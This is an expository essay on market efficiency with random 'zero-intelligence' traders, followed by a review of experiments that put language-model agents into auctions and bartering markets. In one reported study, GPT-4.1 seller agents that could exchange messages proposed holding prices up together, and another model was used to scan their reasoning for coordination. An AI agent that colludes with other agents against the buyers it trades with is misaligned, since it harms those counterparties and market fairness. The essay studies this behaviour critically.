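Keeping old orders does have one advantage, a narrower gap between the best bid and the best ask. With 200 traders, the gap averaged 0.15 without resampling and 0.33 with it. A narrow gap makes it harder for an extramarginal trader to trade, which is why the last column is lower without resampling.

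Gode and Sunder had described the cancellation of old orders as a simplification, but this rule can change efficiency by 41 points. The traders behaved identically under both rules, so the whole difference came from the rules, which supports Gode and Sunder's broader argument that efficiency depends on them.

It is less clear that a market has to cancel old orders. Traders whose orders stand also lose the chance to name another price, so the comparison changes two things at once. LiCalzi and colleagues didn't let traders replace an order with a better one, as people might after waiting a while. Where people can do this, their revised orders could have some of the effect that the resampling rule has for random traders.

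The result for 40 traders is also surprisingly low, given that twelve ZI-C traders reached at least 97% in 1993. LiCalzi and colleagues ended a session once everyone in the queue had taken a turn without a trade, whereas the 1993 software kept starting new queues until time ran out. They consider this difference negligible, which may be true of large markets. With 40 traders, however, missed trades account for about 24 of the 26.5 percentage points lost, and more time would recover many of those trades.

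### How often should a market cancel old orders?

Many rules lie between full resampling and none. LiCalzi and colleagues first tried cancelling all orders with a fixed probability after each trade. With 200 traders, average efficiency was above 90% whenever that probability was at least 70%. With 1,000 traders, a probability of 20% was enough to reach 93%.

Another rule that was tested cancels only the orders far from the latest price. If the last unit sold for 0.60 and the price band is 0.15 wide, the market keeps orders between 0.51 and 0.66 and cancels the rest. Traders who named extreme prices can then try again, while the useful orders stay in the book.

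Both rules could reach similar efficiency, so LiCalzi and colleagues compared them on three other criteria. Two of these were the gap between the best bid and the best ask, because traders learn more about the equilibrium price when it is narrow, and the number of cancelled orders per trade, because cancellations are a nuisance for traders. Full resampling cancelled about 18 orders per trade in the market with 200 traders.

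The third criterion, traders' protection, is the share of their equilibrium profits that traders receive. Unlike profit dispersion, it ignores any profit a trader makes above the equilibrium amount. In the example market, where the equilibrium price is 5.50, suppose the buyer at 10 pays 2 to the seller at 1, the buyer at 8 pays 7 to the seller at 3, and the last pair trades at 5.50. The first seller gets 1 of the 4.50 she would have earned at equilibrium, and the second buyer gets 1 of his 2.50. The others get at least their equilibrium profits. Leaving out the excess, traders receive 10 of their 15 in equilibrium profits, so traders' protection is 67% even though efficiency is 100%.

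Here are the best average results for 200 traders, with the setting that produced each one:

| | Cancel everything with some probability | Cancel outside a price band |
|---|---|---|
| Highest efficiency | 91.1% (probability 95%) | 92.3% (band 0.15 wide) |
| Narrowest gap | 0.152 (probability 0) | 0.118 (band 0.50 wide) |
| Highest traders' protection | 71.8% (probability 70%) | 77.4% (band 0.25 wide) |

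No setting is best on every measure, and those that give the narrowest gaps are far from the best for efficiency. A price band 0.25 wide gives more than 90% efficiency and the highest protection, while full resampling gives 91% efficiency and 71% protection. At high efficiency, the price band also needs slightly fewer cancellations than resampling. LiCalzi and colleagues therefore prefer the band, though they note that nobody had tested it with people, who might use the information in the order book in ways that random traders can't.

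### Price ceilings that shouldn't matter

A price ceiling above the equilibrium price shouldn't affect a competitive market, because nobody needs to trade at a price that high. Economists call such a ceiling non-binding, and the same goes for a price floor below the equilibrium. The economist F. M. Scherer predicted in 1970 that a non-binding ceiling would raise prices by giving sellers an obvious price to collude on, but in laboratory experiments in the early 1980s, such ceilings lowered prices.

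The experimenters suggested that the ceiling forces sellers to open with lower asks, and that buyers respond with lower bids. Gode and Sunder tested whether prices would fall even if nobody responded. They used the values and costs from one of the laboratory studies, which give an equilibrium price of 46.5, and set a ceiling of 47. In one version, the market rejected any bid or ask above 47. In the other, it lowered bids above 47 to 47 and rejected only asks above 47. The random traders ignored the ceiling and drew their prices as before.

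| | No ceiling | High bids rejected | High bids reduced to 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 46.45 | 45.01 | 45.67 |
| Buyers' profit, % of equilibrium profit | 101 | 139 | 121 |
| Sellers' profit, % of equilibrium profit | 99 | 61 | 79 |
| Efficiency | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Sellers lost more than a third of their profit when the market rejected bids above a price ceiling, even though the ceiling was only half a point above the equilibrium price. The ceiling removes the high prices that would otherwise balance the low ones. For example, if one buyer values a unit at 1 and one seller's cost is 0, random trades between them without a ceiling are equally likely to be above or below 0.50, so the average price is 0.50. If the market rejects everything above 0.60, they can trade only between 0 and 0.60, and the average falls to 0.30.

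Gode and Sunder list seven effects of non-binding ceilings on human traders, and their random traders reproduced five:

- Prices cluster below the ceiling, with a long tail of lower prices.
- Prices rise over the course of a trading period.
- Prices vary less towards the end of the period.
- Efficiency stays close to 100%.
- Some profit moves from sellers to buyers.

Random traders can't reproduce the other two findings. When human buyers and sellers differ in bargaining skill, the difference persists under a price ceiling, but ZI-C traders all bargain equally badly. Prices in human markets also overshoot for a while after the experimenters remove the ceiling, which requires traders to have some memory of it.

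The ceiling also has no effect on people once their prices have settled at the equilibrium, whereas it lowers random traders' prices in every period because those prices never settle. This fits Gode and Sunder's view that random traders are a better model of early trading than of trading after people have learned. The simulations show only that a ceiling can lower prices without any change in bidding, so the human traders may still have changed their bids as the experimenters suggested.

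Gode and Sunder conclude that non-binding price ceilings increased efficiency overall in their simulations, but the effect depended on how the market enforced the ceiling. When each trader had only one unit, efficiency was 98.1% without a ceiling, 96.2% if the market rejected bids above the ceiling, and 99.5% if it reduced them to the ceiling. With more extramarginal traders, the figures were 97.4%, 96.3% and 99.1%, in the same order. A ceiling raises efficiency by keeping out sellers whose costs are above it, but rejecting high bids also weakens price priority.

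### Two goods instead of one

So far, every unit has had a fixed value. Outside the laboratory, the value of another loaf of bread to you depends on how much bread you already have and what you would have to give up for it. Economists often study such choices with an Edgeworth box, a diagram of all the ways two people, or two types of people, could divide fixed amounts of two goods. In *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004) put random traders into four economies of this kind.

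In the first economy, the total amount of each good is 1. Type 1 traders start with 0.8 of good X and 0.1 of good Y, and type 2 traders have the rest. If a trader holds *x* and *y* of the two goods, the utilities are

type 1: *x*^0.4 × *y*^0.6

type 2: *x*^0.8 × *y*^0.2

Type 1 has a lot of X and likes Y more, so at the start it would trade some X for as little as 0.08 Y per unit. Type 2 would offer as much as 18 Y per unit of X. A small trade at any price between these limits makes both better off.

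Trading then works as follows:

1. Each trader names a random price at which it would buy a small amount of X and another at which it would sell, choosing only from prices that would raise its utility.
2. If the highest bid is above the lowest ask, the two traders make a small exchange at the midpoint.
3. Everyone recalculates which prices would raise their utility, and the process repeats.

As type 1 gives up X, it wants more Y for each further unit, while type 2 is willing to give less. The range of prices that would benefit both therefore narrows until it disappears, at which point the allocation is Pareto optimal. The Pareto optimal allocations form a line through the box called the contract curve. Every simulated economy ended on this curve, to within half the size of a single trade.

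They did not end at the competitive equilibrium, however. Because each price tends to be near the middle of the range that both sides would accept, the economy follows a path that splits the angle between the two sides' limits. Working out this path for the first economy gives roughly these results for type 1:

| | X | Y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Competitive equilibrium | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
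| End of the middle path | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Type 1 ends up with less of both goods than at the competitive equilibrium. It sells its first units of X for about 1 Y each, although the equilibrium price is 1.46. The price later rises to about 1.55, but by then type 1 has sold a lot of X too cheaply. Type 2 gains what type 1 loses, so the final allocation is still Pareto optimal.

Pareto optimality is also a weaker standard than 100% allocative efficiency in the laboratory markets. Values in those markets are in money and can be added up, so only the allocations with the largest total are fully efficient. In the Edgeworth box, an allocation can be Pareto optimal, and so lie on the contract curve, even if it gives nearly all the gains to one side.

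Gode and colleagues credit the outcome to the structure of the market, but the double auction probably deserves less credit here than in Gode and Sunder's 1993 markets. These traders can buy and sell both goods as often as they like, which amounts to the resale that the earlier markets excluded. People who kept making small, mutually beneficial trades by any other procedure would also approach the contract curve. The auction mainly affects where on the curve they end up.

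In a small human session, Gode and colleagues gave 28 people green and red chips, with tables showing how much each combination was worth to them. The participants walked around the room looking for partners, as Chamberlin's students had done. All of them traded, and 26 ended up better off. One side reached 93% of its competitive equilibrium utility on average, and the other 110%. So people came fairly close to the contract curve without a double auction, although this was a single session with inexperienced traders.

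Convergence can also occur without random prices. Suppose any finite number of traders repeatedly submit sealed limit orders, each naming the worst price the trader would accept, to a central double auction. If nobody bids strategically, no trades occur exactly when the current allocation is Pareto optimal. From any other allocation, repeated auctions lead towards a Pareto optimal one in which nobody is worse off than at the start.

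The assumption about strategy matters a great deal, because clever traders can fail to make a trade that honest or random ones would make. If a buyer who would pay 10 bids 4 in the hope of a bargain, and a seller who would accept 1 asks for 6, the auction produces no trade, even though they could gain 9 between them.

### What if traders can resell an asset?

In the two-good economy, traders want the goods for their own use. Buying to resell later is harder because the buyer has to guess the future price. Sunder reports that the efficiency of random traders carries over from a single double auction to several linked ones, but declines if traders hold inventories between the markets.

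Shares are an extreme case, since people often buy them only for the dividends and the resale price. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams created a laboratory market for such an asset in 1988. In one version, nine people traded for 15 periods. Each share paid a random dividend averaging 12 cents per period and could be exchanged for $1.80 at the end. The expected value of holding a share from period *t* onwards was therefore

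*D* = $0.12 × (16 − *t*) + $1.80

which fell from $3.60 in the first period to $1.92 in the last. The traders could see this value on their screens. Some started with more cash and others with more shares, but everyone's initial holdings were worth $13.05.

A share had the same expected value for everyone, so people had little reason to trade, but inexperienced people traded a lot anyway. Prices typically started below the expected value, rose far above it for several periods, and crashed near the end. These bubbles tended to disappear once the same people had gained experience with the market.

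ZI-C traders can't produce a bubble like this. A ZI-C buyer would never pay more than *D*, and a seller would never accept less, so they could trade only at *D*. Duffy and Ünver (2004), in *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders*, therefore dropped the no-loss constraint. Their traders needed only enough cash to pay for a bid, or a share to sell, which is an ordinary budget constraint that allows losses.

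Duffy and Ünver also gave the traders some features that Gode and Sunder's lacked:

- **Anchoring.** Each price is a weighted average of a random number, *u*, and the previous period's average price, *p*. A trader names (1 − α)*u* + α*p*, where α is between 0 and 1.
- **Weak foresight.** A trader whose turn comes is randomly assigned to buy or sell. The chance of buying starts near one half and falls by a fixed amount, φ, each period.
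- **A range for random prices.** The number *u* lies between 0 and κ times the share's current expected value, where κ is greater than 2.

The anchor for the first period is zero, so the first prices are low. After that, each period's average price pulls up the next one. Ignoring cash limits, foresight and the question of which bids meet which asks, the average price follows

new price = (1 − α) × κ*D* ÷ 2 + α × old price

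With α at 0.8 and κ at 4, which are illustrative values, this gives:

| Period | Expected value of a share | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.60 | $1.44 |
| 3 | $3.36 | $3.38 |
| 5 | $3.12 | $4.45 |
| 9 | $2.64 | $5.11 |
| 12 | $2.28 | $4.94 |
| 15 | $1.92 | $4.51 |

The price rises above the expected value even though the traders never expect to profit from resale. It peaks in the ninth period and then declines slowly. Weak foresight can make the decline steeper, because it leads to more sellers and fewer buyers as the end approaches.

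Duffy and Ünver chose their parameters to fit several features of the human data from this version of the market. They report that the same model, without further adjustment, also tracked human results in other versions that experimenters had designed to prevent bubbles. For one experiment in which people could only buy or only sell, they removed weak foresight and refitted the simpler model.

The model fits other versions well, which is reassuring, but it only partly explains why prices rise so high. The formula draws prices towards κ*D* ÷ 2, which would equal the expected value if κ were 2. Duffy and Ünver noted this and chose a higher κ to match the data, so the overpricing is partly built in. The model shows that a bubble doesn't require speculation, though people may still have speculated in the experiments.

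A bubble also can't show up as low allocative efficiency in this market. If everyone values a share equally and cares only about its average return, moving it from one person to another creates no surplus. A buyer who pays $5 for a share worth $2.64 loses $2.36, and the seller gains the same amount. The efficiency percentage is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by a maximum surplus of zero.

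### What if traders misjudge the value?

Traders may also disagree about an asset because they have different information or interpret it badly. Suppose a share pays $10 if a company finds oil and nothing otherwise, and one company in five does. A geologist's report, which is right 80% of the time, predicts oil. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance of oil is

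(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

so the share is worth $5 on average. Psychologists have found that people often neglect how rare an event is. A trader who looked only at the report's accuracy would put the chance at 80% and value the share at $8. She could pay $7 and believe that she was obeying the no-loss constraint.

Karim Jamal and Sunder studied double auctions for assets with uncertain payoffs in 1996 and 2001. According to Sunder, prices converged to the same equilibrium whether the traders applied Bayes' rule, estimated probabilities from experience or used simple rules that psychologists know to be biased. In the oil example, the price would end up near $5 even if the traders' initial estimate were $8.

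This result is stronger than ZI-C traders could provide, because here the market has to correct mistakes about value as well as allocate goods to the right traders. But these traders are also less simple, because they have a rule for interpreting information, even if it's a bad one, while ZI-C traders choose prices at random. The result is also about where prices settle, so it isn't direct evidence that the right traders end up with the asset.

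### Which conditions does efficiency depend on?

For goods that can't be resold, random traders need several chances to trade, as well as the no-loss constraint and price priority, to reach high efficiency. The 1993 claim that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the double auction was too general, because even with price priority, half the surplus could be lost if traders got only one chance.

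The auction's rules matter less for efficiency when people can trade goods back and forth, because traders can correct early mistakes as long as they keep accepting trades that help both sides. The Edgeworth-box result is therefore weak support for the double auction in particular, though it is good evidence that people don't have to maximise anything to reach a Pareto optimum.

Assets with a common value need a separate test. Sunder writes that markets have characteristics "largely robust to significant variations in the behavior of participating agents". This claim is reasonable for allocative efficiency in the kind of market he and Gode tested in 1993, but it doesn't fit prices in the 1988 asset market, where experienced people largely avoided the bubbles that inexperienced people produced under the same rules.

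## What happens when AI agents replace the random bidders?

Unlike ZI-C traders, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can read a market's price history, reason about other traders and follow an instruction to maximise profit. But when language models filled both sides of a market like Smith's, they left between 9% and 64% of the surplus unrealised, depending on the model and the round.

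### Smith's market with language models

Struski and colleagues rebuilt Smith's first test with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. As in 1962, values and costs ran from $0.75 to $3.25, and supply and demand crossed at a price of $2.00 and a quantity of six units. Every trader in a market was a separate copy of the same model and could trade one unit in each of five rounds. Up to 300 times per round, the software picked a trader at random and let it name a price. A new bid or ask had to beat the standing one, and trades took place at the standing order's price. The researchers told the models to maximise profit and never to trade at a loss, but the market would have executed a losing trade.

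They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows average efficiency over ten runs, with the average number of trades in brackets:

| Round | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% (2.6) | 83% (5.4) | 79% (5.5) |
| 2 | 59% (3.8) | 70% (4.6) | 86% (5.7) |
| 3 | 56% (3.0) | 66% (3.9) | 89% (5.7) |
| 4 | 36% (2.2) | 58% (3.3) | 89% (5.8) |
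| 5 | 67% (3.5) | 72% (4.1) | 91% (6.2) |

Only GPT-5.4 mini improved fairly steadily. Its alpha, the typical distance of prices from the equilibrium, fell from 27.6% to 11.7%, while Smith's students ended at 3.5%. The other two models' prices stayed about as far from the equilibrium throughout, except that GPT-5.4 improved modestly at the end.

Struski and colleagues compared the language models with Smith's students but not with random bidders. Gode and Sunder's ZI-C traders realised at least 97% of the surplus in 1993, but comparing the models with them means comparing results across studies. Those traders could each have several units, which they had to trade in a fixed order, and the market cancelled all old orders after every trade. Nobody has shown that ZI-C traders would reach 97% under the rules that the language models faced.

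### Why did the models trade so little?

Most of the models' new offers beat the standing one by a single cent. This keeps as much profit as possible for the trader who makes the offer, but it uses up turns. If every turn narrows the gap between the best bid and the best ask by one cent, the 300 turns in a round can close gaps totalling $3.00, which is enough for three trades that each start from a one-dollar gap. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades.

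A trader can end the waiting by crossing the spread, or accepting the best price on the other side. Gemini agents did this when the gap between the best bid and the best ask averaged about 50 cents. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap was close to zero. In the GPT-5.4 mini markets, buyers crossed gaps of around 25 cents, while sellers mostly waited.

A random bidder, by contrast, can close the gap between bid and ask in one turn. Suppose the best bid is $1.80, the best ask is $2.20, and the next buyer to act has a value of $3.25. A ZI-C buyer draws a bid between zero and $3.25 and has a 32% chance of reaching the ask. A buyer who bids $1.81 instead can't trade on that turn, though a seller may later come down to meet her bid. Closing the gap one cent at a time takes 40 turns.

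GPT-5.4 agents weren't consistently greedy, though. After one side made the first offer of an experiment, the other side's first offer was almost always exactly at the value or cost of the trader making it, which would leave that trader no profit. The same agents then haggled over single cents.

The models also completed some of the wrong trades, so slow trading explains only part of the lost surplus. In this market, the best trade is worth $2.50, the next $2.00, then $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and nothing, so the five best trades realise the full surplus of $7.50. GPT-5.4 mini averaged at least 5.5 trades in every round but never realised more than 91% of the surplus, so most of its losses must have come from extramarginal traders displacing intramarginal ones. In GPT-5.4's worst round, the market averaged 2.2 trades and realised 36% of the surplus, while the best 2.2 trades would have realised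 about 64%.

One-cent steps may also help explain this. Price priority works for ZI-C traders because a buyer with a higher value tends to bid more. If the best bid is $1.50 and every buyer responds with $1.51, a buyer who values the unit at $3.25 bids no more than one who values it at $1.75. Buyers with lower values drop out only when the price rises above those values. If a seller accepts before then, the unit goes to whoever bid last.

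Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have produced more trades, but they reply that speed matters too, since a slow market stays inefficient until it settles. That is fair, but the instructions mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size. Smith's students could at least sense time passing. An agent that doesn't know when the round will end can't easily weigh a better price against the risk of missing a trade.

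Surprisingly, the smallest model did best, but the experiment can't show that larger models are worse traders. It compared only three models, and the two large ones failed in different ways. Struski and colleagues call for a separate study of model size.

### Does it help to know everyone's values?

A trader who knew all the buyers' values and sellers' costs could work out the efficient trades before the auction began. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found that giving language models this information usually made their markets less efficient.

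They used a one-shot auction with three buyers and three sellers, each with one unit to trade. All six submit a single price at the same time, and nobody can revise it. The auction then works as follows:

1. Rank the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest.
2. Pair the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on.
3. Let each pair trade at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and stop at the first pair that fails.

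Buyers couldn't bid above their values and sellers couldn't ask below their costs, so the no-loss constraint was a rule of this auction. In the "coarse" condition, the agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In the "full" condition, they also knew everyone's exact values and costs. The table shows efficiency across 30 markets for five of the ten models:

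| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Efficiency fell for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Even in the first column, the models had more information than traders had in Smith's or Gode and Sunder's markets, where nobody knew how the others ranked. So the drop measures the effect of going from some shared information to complete information.

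The ranking of the agents' offers was nearly perfect for matching buyers with sellers, but the bids and asks were too far apart. Erdogan and colleagues calculated how much surplus each market would have realised if every profitable pair formed in step 2 had traded, even where the bid was below the ask. The figure was above 99% for every model in both conditions.

The three intramarginal pairs of the example market show how this can happen. Here are two sets of prices that they might submit:

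| Value and cost | Moderate bid and ask | Ambitious bid and ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 6.50 and 4.50 | 6 and 5 |
| 8 and 3 | 6.20 and 5 | 4.50 and 6 |
| 6 and 5 | 5.80 and 5.40 | 4 and 7 |

Both sets of prices put the buyers and sellers in the same, correct order. With the moderate prices, all three pairs trade and efficiency is 100%. With the ambitious ones, only the first pair trades, for a gain of 9 out of a possible 15, or 60%. The seller at 3 can see that the buyer at 8 would still profit at 6, so he asks for 6. The buyer can see that the seller would still profit at 4.50, so she bids 4.50. They don't trade because each is trying to take most of the gain, which leaves her bid below his ask.

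Under full information, every model asked for more above its costs when selling, and every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below its values when buying. Efficiency fell most where even the least valuable of the efficient trades was worth a lot, because missing that trade loses more value and traders have more to bargain over. Full information also lowered efficiency when two different models traded with each other, by between 5 and 15 points in all six combinations that Erdogan and colleagues tried.

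Agents in a continuous auction could try again after a failed offer, so the losses might be much smaller there. But intelligence seems to help most in the one-shot auction. LiCalzi and colleagues' random traders realised only about half the surplus when they got one try, while the language models with rankings realised more than 90% in each row of the table. The two studies differed in matching rules and information, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. Its direction makes sense, though, because it helps to think about a price when you have only one chance to name it.

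### A market with random bidders as a baseline

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compared language models with random bidders. It simulated ten households that sold surplus solar power to ten neighbours in a daily auction. Anyone could also trade with the electricity company, which paid 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and charged 20, so any price in between was better for both buyer and seller.

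The random bidders drew their prices from 10 to 20 cents. They never risked a loss, so they were in effect ZI-C traders. The second group used a simple learning program, which mostly repeated the price that had earned the most so far and sometimes tried another at random. The third group used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which received its own last ten prices and results.

The language models traded far more electricity than the other two groups at first. The learning program caught up after about 40 days, but the random bidders stayed behind for all 100. Their result is consistent with Gode and Sunder's because each household had only one try per day. If all households trade the same amount, the number of trades equals the number of bids among the ten highest of the 20 random prices. Bids and asks come from the same range, so that number is five on average. Half the possible trades therefore fail,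 much as in LiCalzi and colleagues' market without resampling.

If the unmatched households could draw new prices on the same day, half of the remaining trades would go through on each try, for an expected total of 97% after five tries. So the experiment shows that language models can beat random bidders when the rules allow only one attempt, but most of that advantage would probably disappear if the rules allowed several.

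Lotfi and colleagues also raised both of the electricity company's prices by 7 cents after the learning program had settled on its prices. This time all three kinds of bidder traded in the same market. The learning program kept naming prices that had worked before and did worse than the random bidders, which drew from the new range. The language models did about as well as before the change.

When all the households used language models, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents over the 100 days and was still rising at the end. The market did not become less efficient, because the amount traded stayed high, but the buyers' share of the gains fell from about 60% to 20%. Lotfi and colleagues explain that sellers noticed buyers would accept almost any price below the 20 cents that the company charges. This explanation is incomplete, because sellers would also do better by accepting almost any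 price above 10 cents, and buyers could have used that to push the price down.

### Are high prices a sign of collusion?

Rising prices could also mean that the sellers are colluding to keep prices up at the buyers' expense. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested this with five buyers and five sellers, mostly copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A lot of metal cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In some sessions, the sellers could send one another a message every round.

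The sellers used the messages much as one would fear. One wrote to the others, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". When another language model rated the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination, it gave higher scores to sellers who could exchange messages. The effect on what buyers paid is much less certain. The table shows averages with 95% confidence intervals, and each of the first two rows comes from ten sessions:

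| Condition | Trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) |
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) |
| Messages and a warning from the boss | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 (200 to 593) |

The intervals in the first two rows overlap for both price and profit, so either difference could be due to chance. If the averages are right, the sellers who exchanged messages got slightly higher prices but earned less, because they sold less. At $90.52, a sale earns $10.52, so a profit of $451 corresponds to about 43 sales out of a possible 150. The same calculation gives about 79 sales without messages. Dividing one average by another is rough, but it suggests efficiency was low in both conditions, at around 29% with messages and 53% without. All the buyers have the same value and all the sellers the same cost, so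 no one can take the place of a better trader, and the whole loss must come from missed trades.

The price in the last row is clearly higher, but the boss had told the sellers that management would score them on their average price and decommission them if they didn't keep healthy margins. Sellers who asked for more after reading that message may just have been following orders, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge.

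They count prices above $90 as higher than competitive because $90 is halfway between cost and value. But at any price between $80 and $100, five buyers want to buy and five sellers want to sell, so supply equals demand and $96 is as much an equilibrium as $90. The 15 cents that Lotfi and colleagues treat as the equilibrium in the energy market has the same problem. The midpoint is a reasonable standard for a fair split, but a price above it isn't evidence that competition has failed.

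Struski and colleagues object more generally that reading a high price as collusion assumes honest traders would have reached the equilibrium. Their GPT-5.4 mini agents couldn't message each other, yet the average price in every round was between $2.13 and $2.33, above the equilibrium of $2.00. Agrawal and colleagues also treat repeated one-cent cuts as a possible signal between sellers, but Struski and colleagues found that these models usually bid in such small steps. To detect collusion from prices, you would need to know what the same models do when they aren't colluding.

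This objection doesn't apply to the messages, because a seller who asks its rivals not to undercut one another is proposing to collude even if the proposal fails.

### Who tells the agent what a thing is worth?

All these experimenters gave their agents exact values for the goods. An agent that shops for a real person has to find out what the person wants, and a spending limit is a poor substitute. As Gjerstad and Shachat argued about ZI-C traders, whoever runs a market can check whether a buyer has the money but not whether the good is worth the price to her.

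In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week. According to *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated with the others in a chat channel without consulting the employee again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants were broadly satisfied.

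One of them, however, had an agent that bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well, and the purchase broke no spending limit. But a second snowboard is usually worth much less than the first, and the agent didn't know he already had one.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well AI agents knew the preferences of the people they traded for. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with an agent for about five minutes, and the agents then traded the books for them. The employees also ranked ten books. Across pairs of these books, the agent's preference matched the employee's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers 61% surprisingly good for such a short chat and says the agents traded well. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the employees'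 preferences.

A simple calculation shows why better trading can't make up for wrong values. In the earlier example, two buyers value a unit at 10 and 4, and random bids up to those values give it to the buyer who values it more 80% of the time. Now suppose the agents sometimes swap the two values, and get them the right way round only 61% of the time. I use Anthropic's figure here just as an illustration, since it concerns one person's view of two books, not two people's values for the same book.

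| | Agents right 61% of the time | Agents always right |
|---|---|---|
| Random bids up to the supposed value | 57% | 80% |
| Unit always goes to the higher supposed value | 61% | 100% |

Correcting the values adds 23 points even if the bidding stays random, whereas replacing random bids with a perfect auction adds only four points if the values remain this unreliable.

Some agents also fail to act on a value they do know. In a separate experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, pairs of agents bargained over one item. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 13 of the 180 negotiations in which it didn't know the other side's exact value. In 11 of these cases, it had concluded in its written reasoning that it should reject the offer. For example, a buyer with a value of 41.40 accepted a price of 55 after working out that it would lose 13.60. The experimenters' software blocked all 13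 deals, which it could do only because it had access to the agents' values.

### Could a mandate do the job?

An owner could write the limits into a payment mandate, a signed authorisation that a market checks before it lets an agent buy. A cap of $100 on total spending works like the budget in Project Deal and would still have allowed the second snowboard. But a separate cap for each item, set at what the item is worth to the owner, would be a no-loss constraint. The market could enforce it without guessing anyone's value, because the owner has supplied it.

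The cap would still have to be set correctly. An owner who sets a $50 cap for "a snowboard" has to remember to lower it after the first purchase, and an agent that fills in the cap after a five-minute chat will often get it wrong.

The cap also has to stay secret from the other traders. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go as high as $1,000. Her agent needs the $1,000 figure to decide when to walk away, but if the seller's agent gets it too, it can raise its price accordingly. In the researchers' auctions, giving exact values only to the sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to the buyers lowered it.

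It may therefore be better to give information about each side's preferences to the market mechanism than to the traders. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, where two agents exchanged several kinds of goods. When the agents negotiated directly, they realised more of the possible gains if they were given only the other side's ranking of the goods than if they were given its exact values. When a third copy of the model proposed a trade for both to accept or reject, exact information worked best and brought the total gain close to the maximum. This mediator was instructed to maximise the total gain, so it had no reason to use the information against either side. The comparison covers four models, and it changed the instructions and the form of the negotiation as well as who received the information.

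Economists and AI researchers have begun to propose markets designed for agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect that a large economy of AI agents will otherwise emerge unplanned, and they consider using auctions to share resources fairly. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, argues that the protocols for commerce between agents lack an allocation layer to decide who gets a scarce good. Aldridge also thinks the main constraint on market design has shifted from traders' rationality to how much they can report about what they want. The book swap fits that description, since the agents could trade but had too little information.

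### When is a simple bidder good enough?

A ZI-C agent needs only a value and a source of random numbers. It can't collude, it doesn't hold out for a better price, and knowing its rivals' values wouldn't change its bids. A market of such agents could well be more efficient than a market of language models if traders get many chances to name a price, the best offers are served first and the agents' values are reliable. This is an inference from separate studies. In the only direct comparison, the language models did better, under rules that gave each trader one try per day.

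The owner of a simple bidder gives up some of her share of the gains from trade. Suppose her value is 10 and a patient seller keeps asking for 9. Her ZI-C bidder has a 10% chance of reaching that ask on each turn, and an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns. She then gains only 1, even if the seller's cost was 1 and he would have accepted 5. In a busy market, another seller would probably undercut him first. With only one seller, or several who have agreed not to compete, no one would.

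She could tell the agent that her value is only 7. The agent would never pay more than 7, but it would also miss every unit that costs more, including those she would gladly buy at 8. A program like Cliff and Bruten's ZIP trader adjusts its profit margin to the prices it observes, so it avoids choosing a fixed limit, and it is still far simpler than a language model.

Project Deal gives some idea of how much an owner loses by having a weaker agent, although even the weaker agent there was a language model, not a random bidder. Claude Opus 4.5 represented some participants, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent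 to bargain hard made no significant difference.

Most of that advantage came at someone else's expense, though Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku, which may have created some new gains. The participants who had the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as no less fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred what Haiku got them.

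## Can an institution be rational when its members are not?

In a market of random bidders, the buyers who value the goods most usually get them, even though nobody works out who those buyers are. In his 2023 chapter, Sunder explains this by saying that "certain kinds of intelligence" seem to be "embedded in the rules and structure" of markets, by which he means the extraction of surplus. He isn't claiming that the auction has a mind. In *Determinants of economic interaction*, Sunder (2006) calls institutions human artifacts, which economists can study without ascribing intentions or free will to them.

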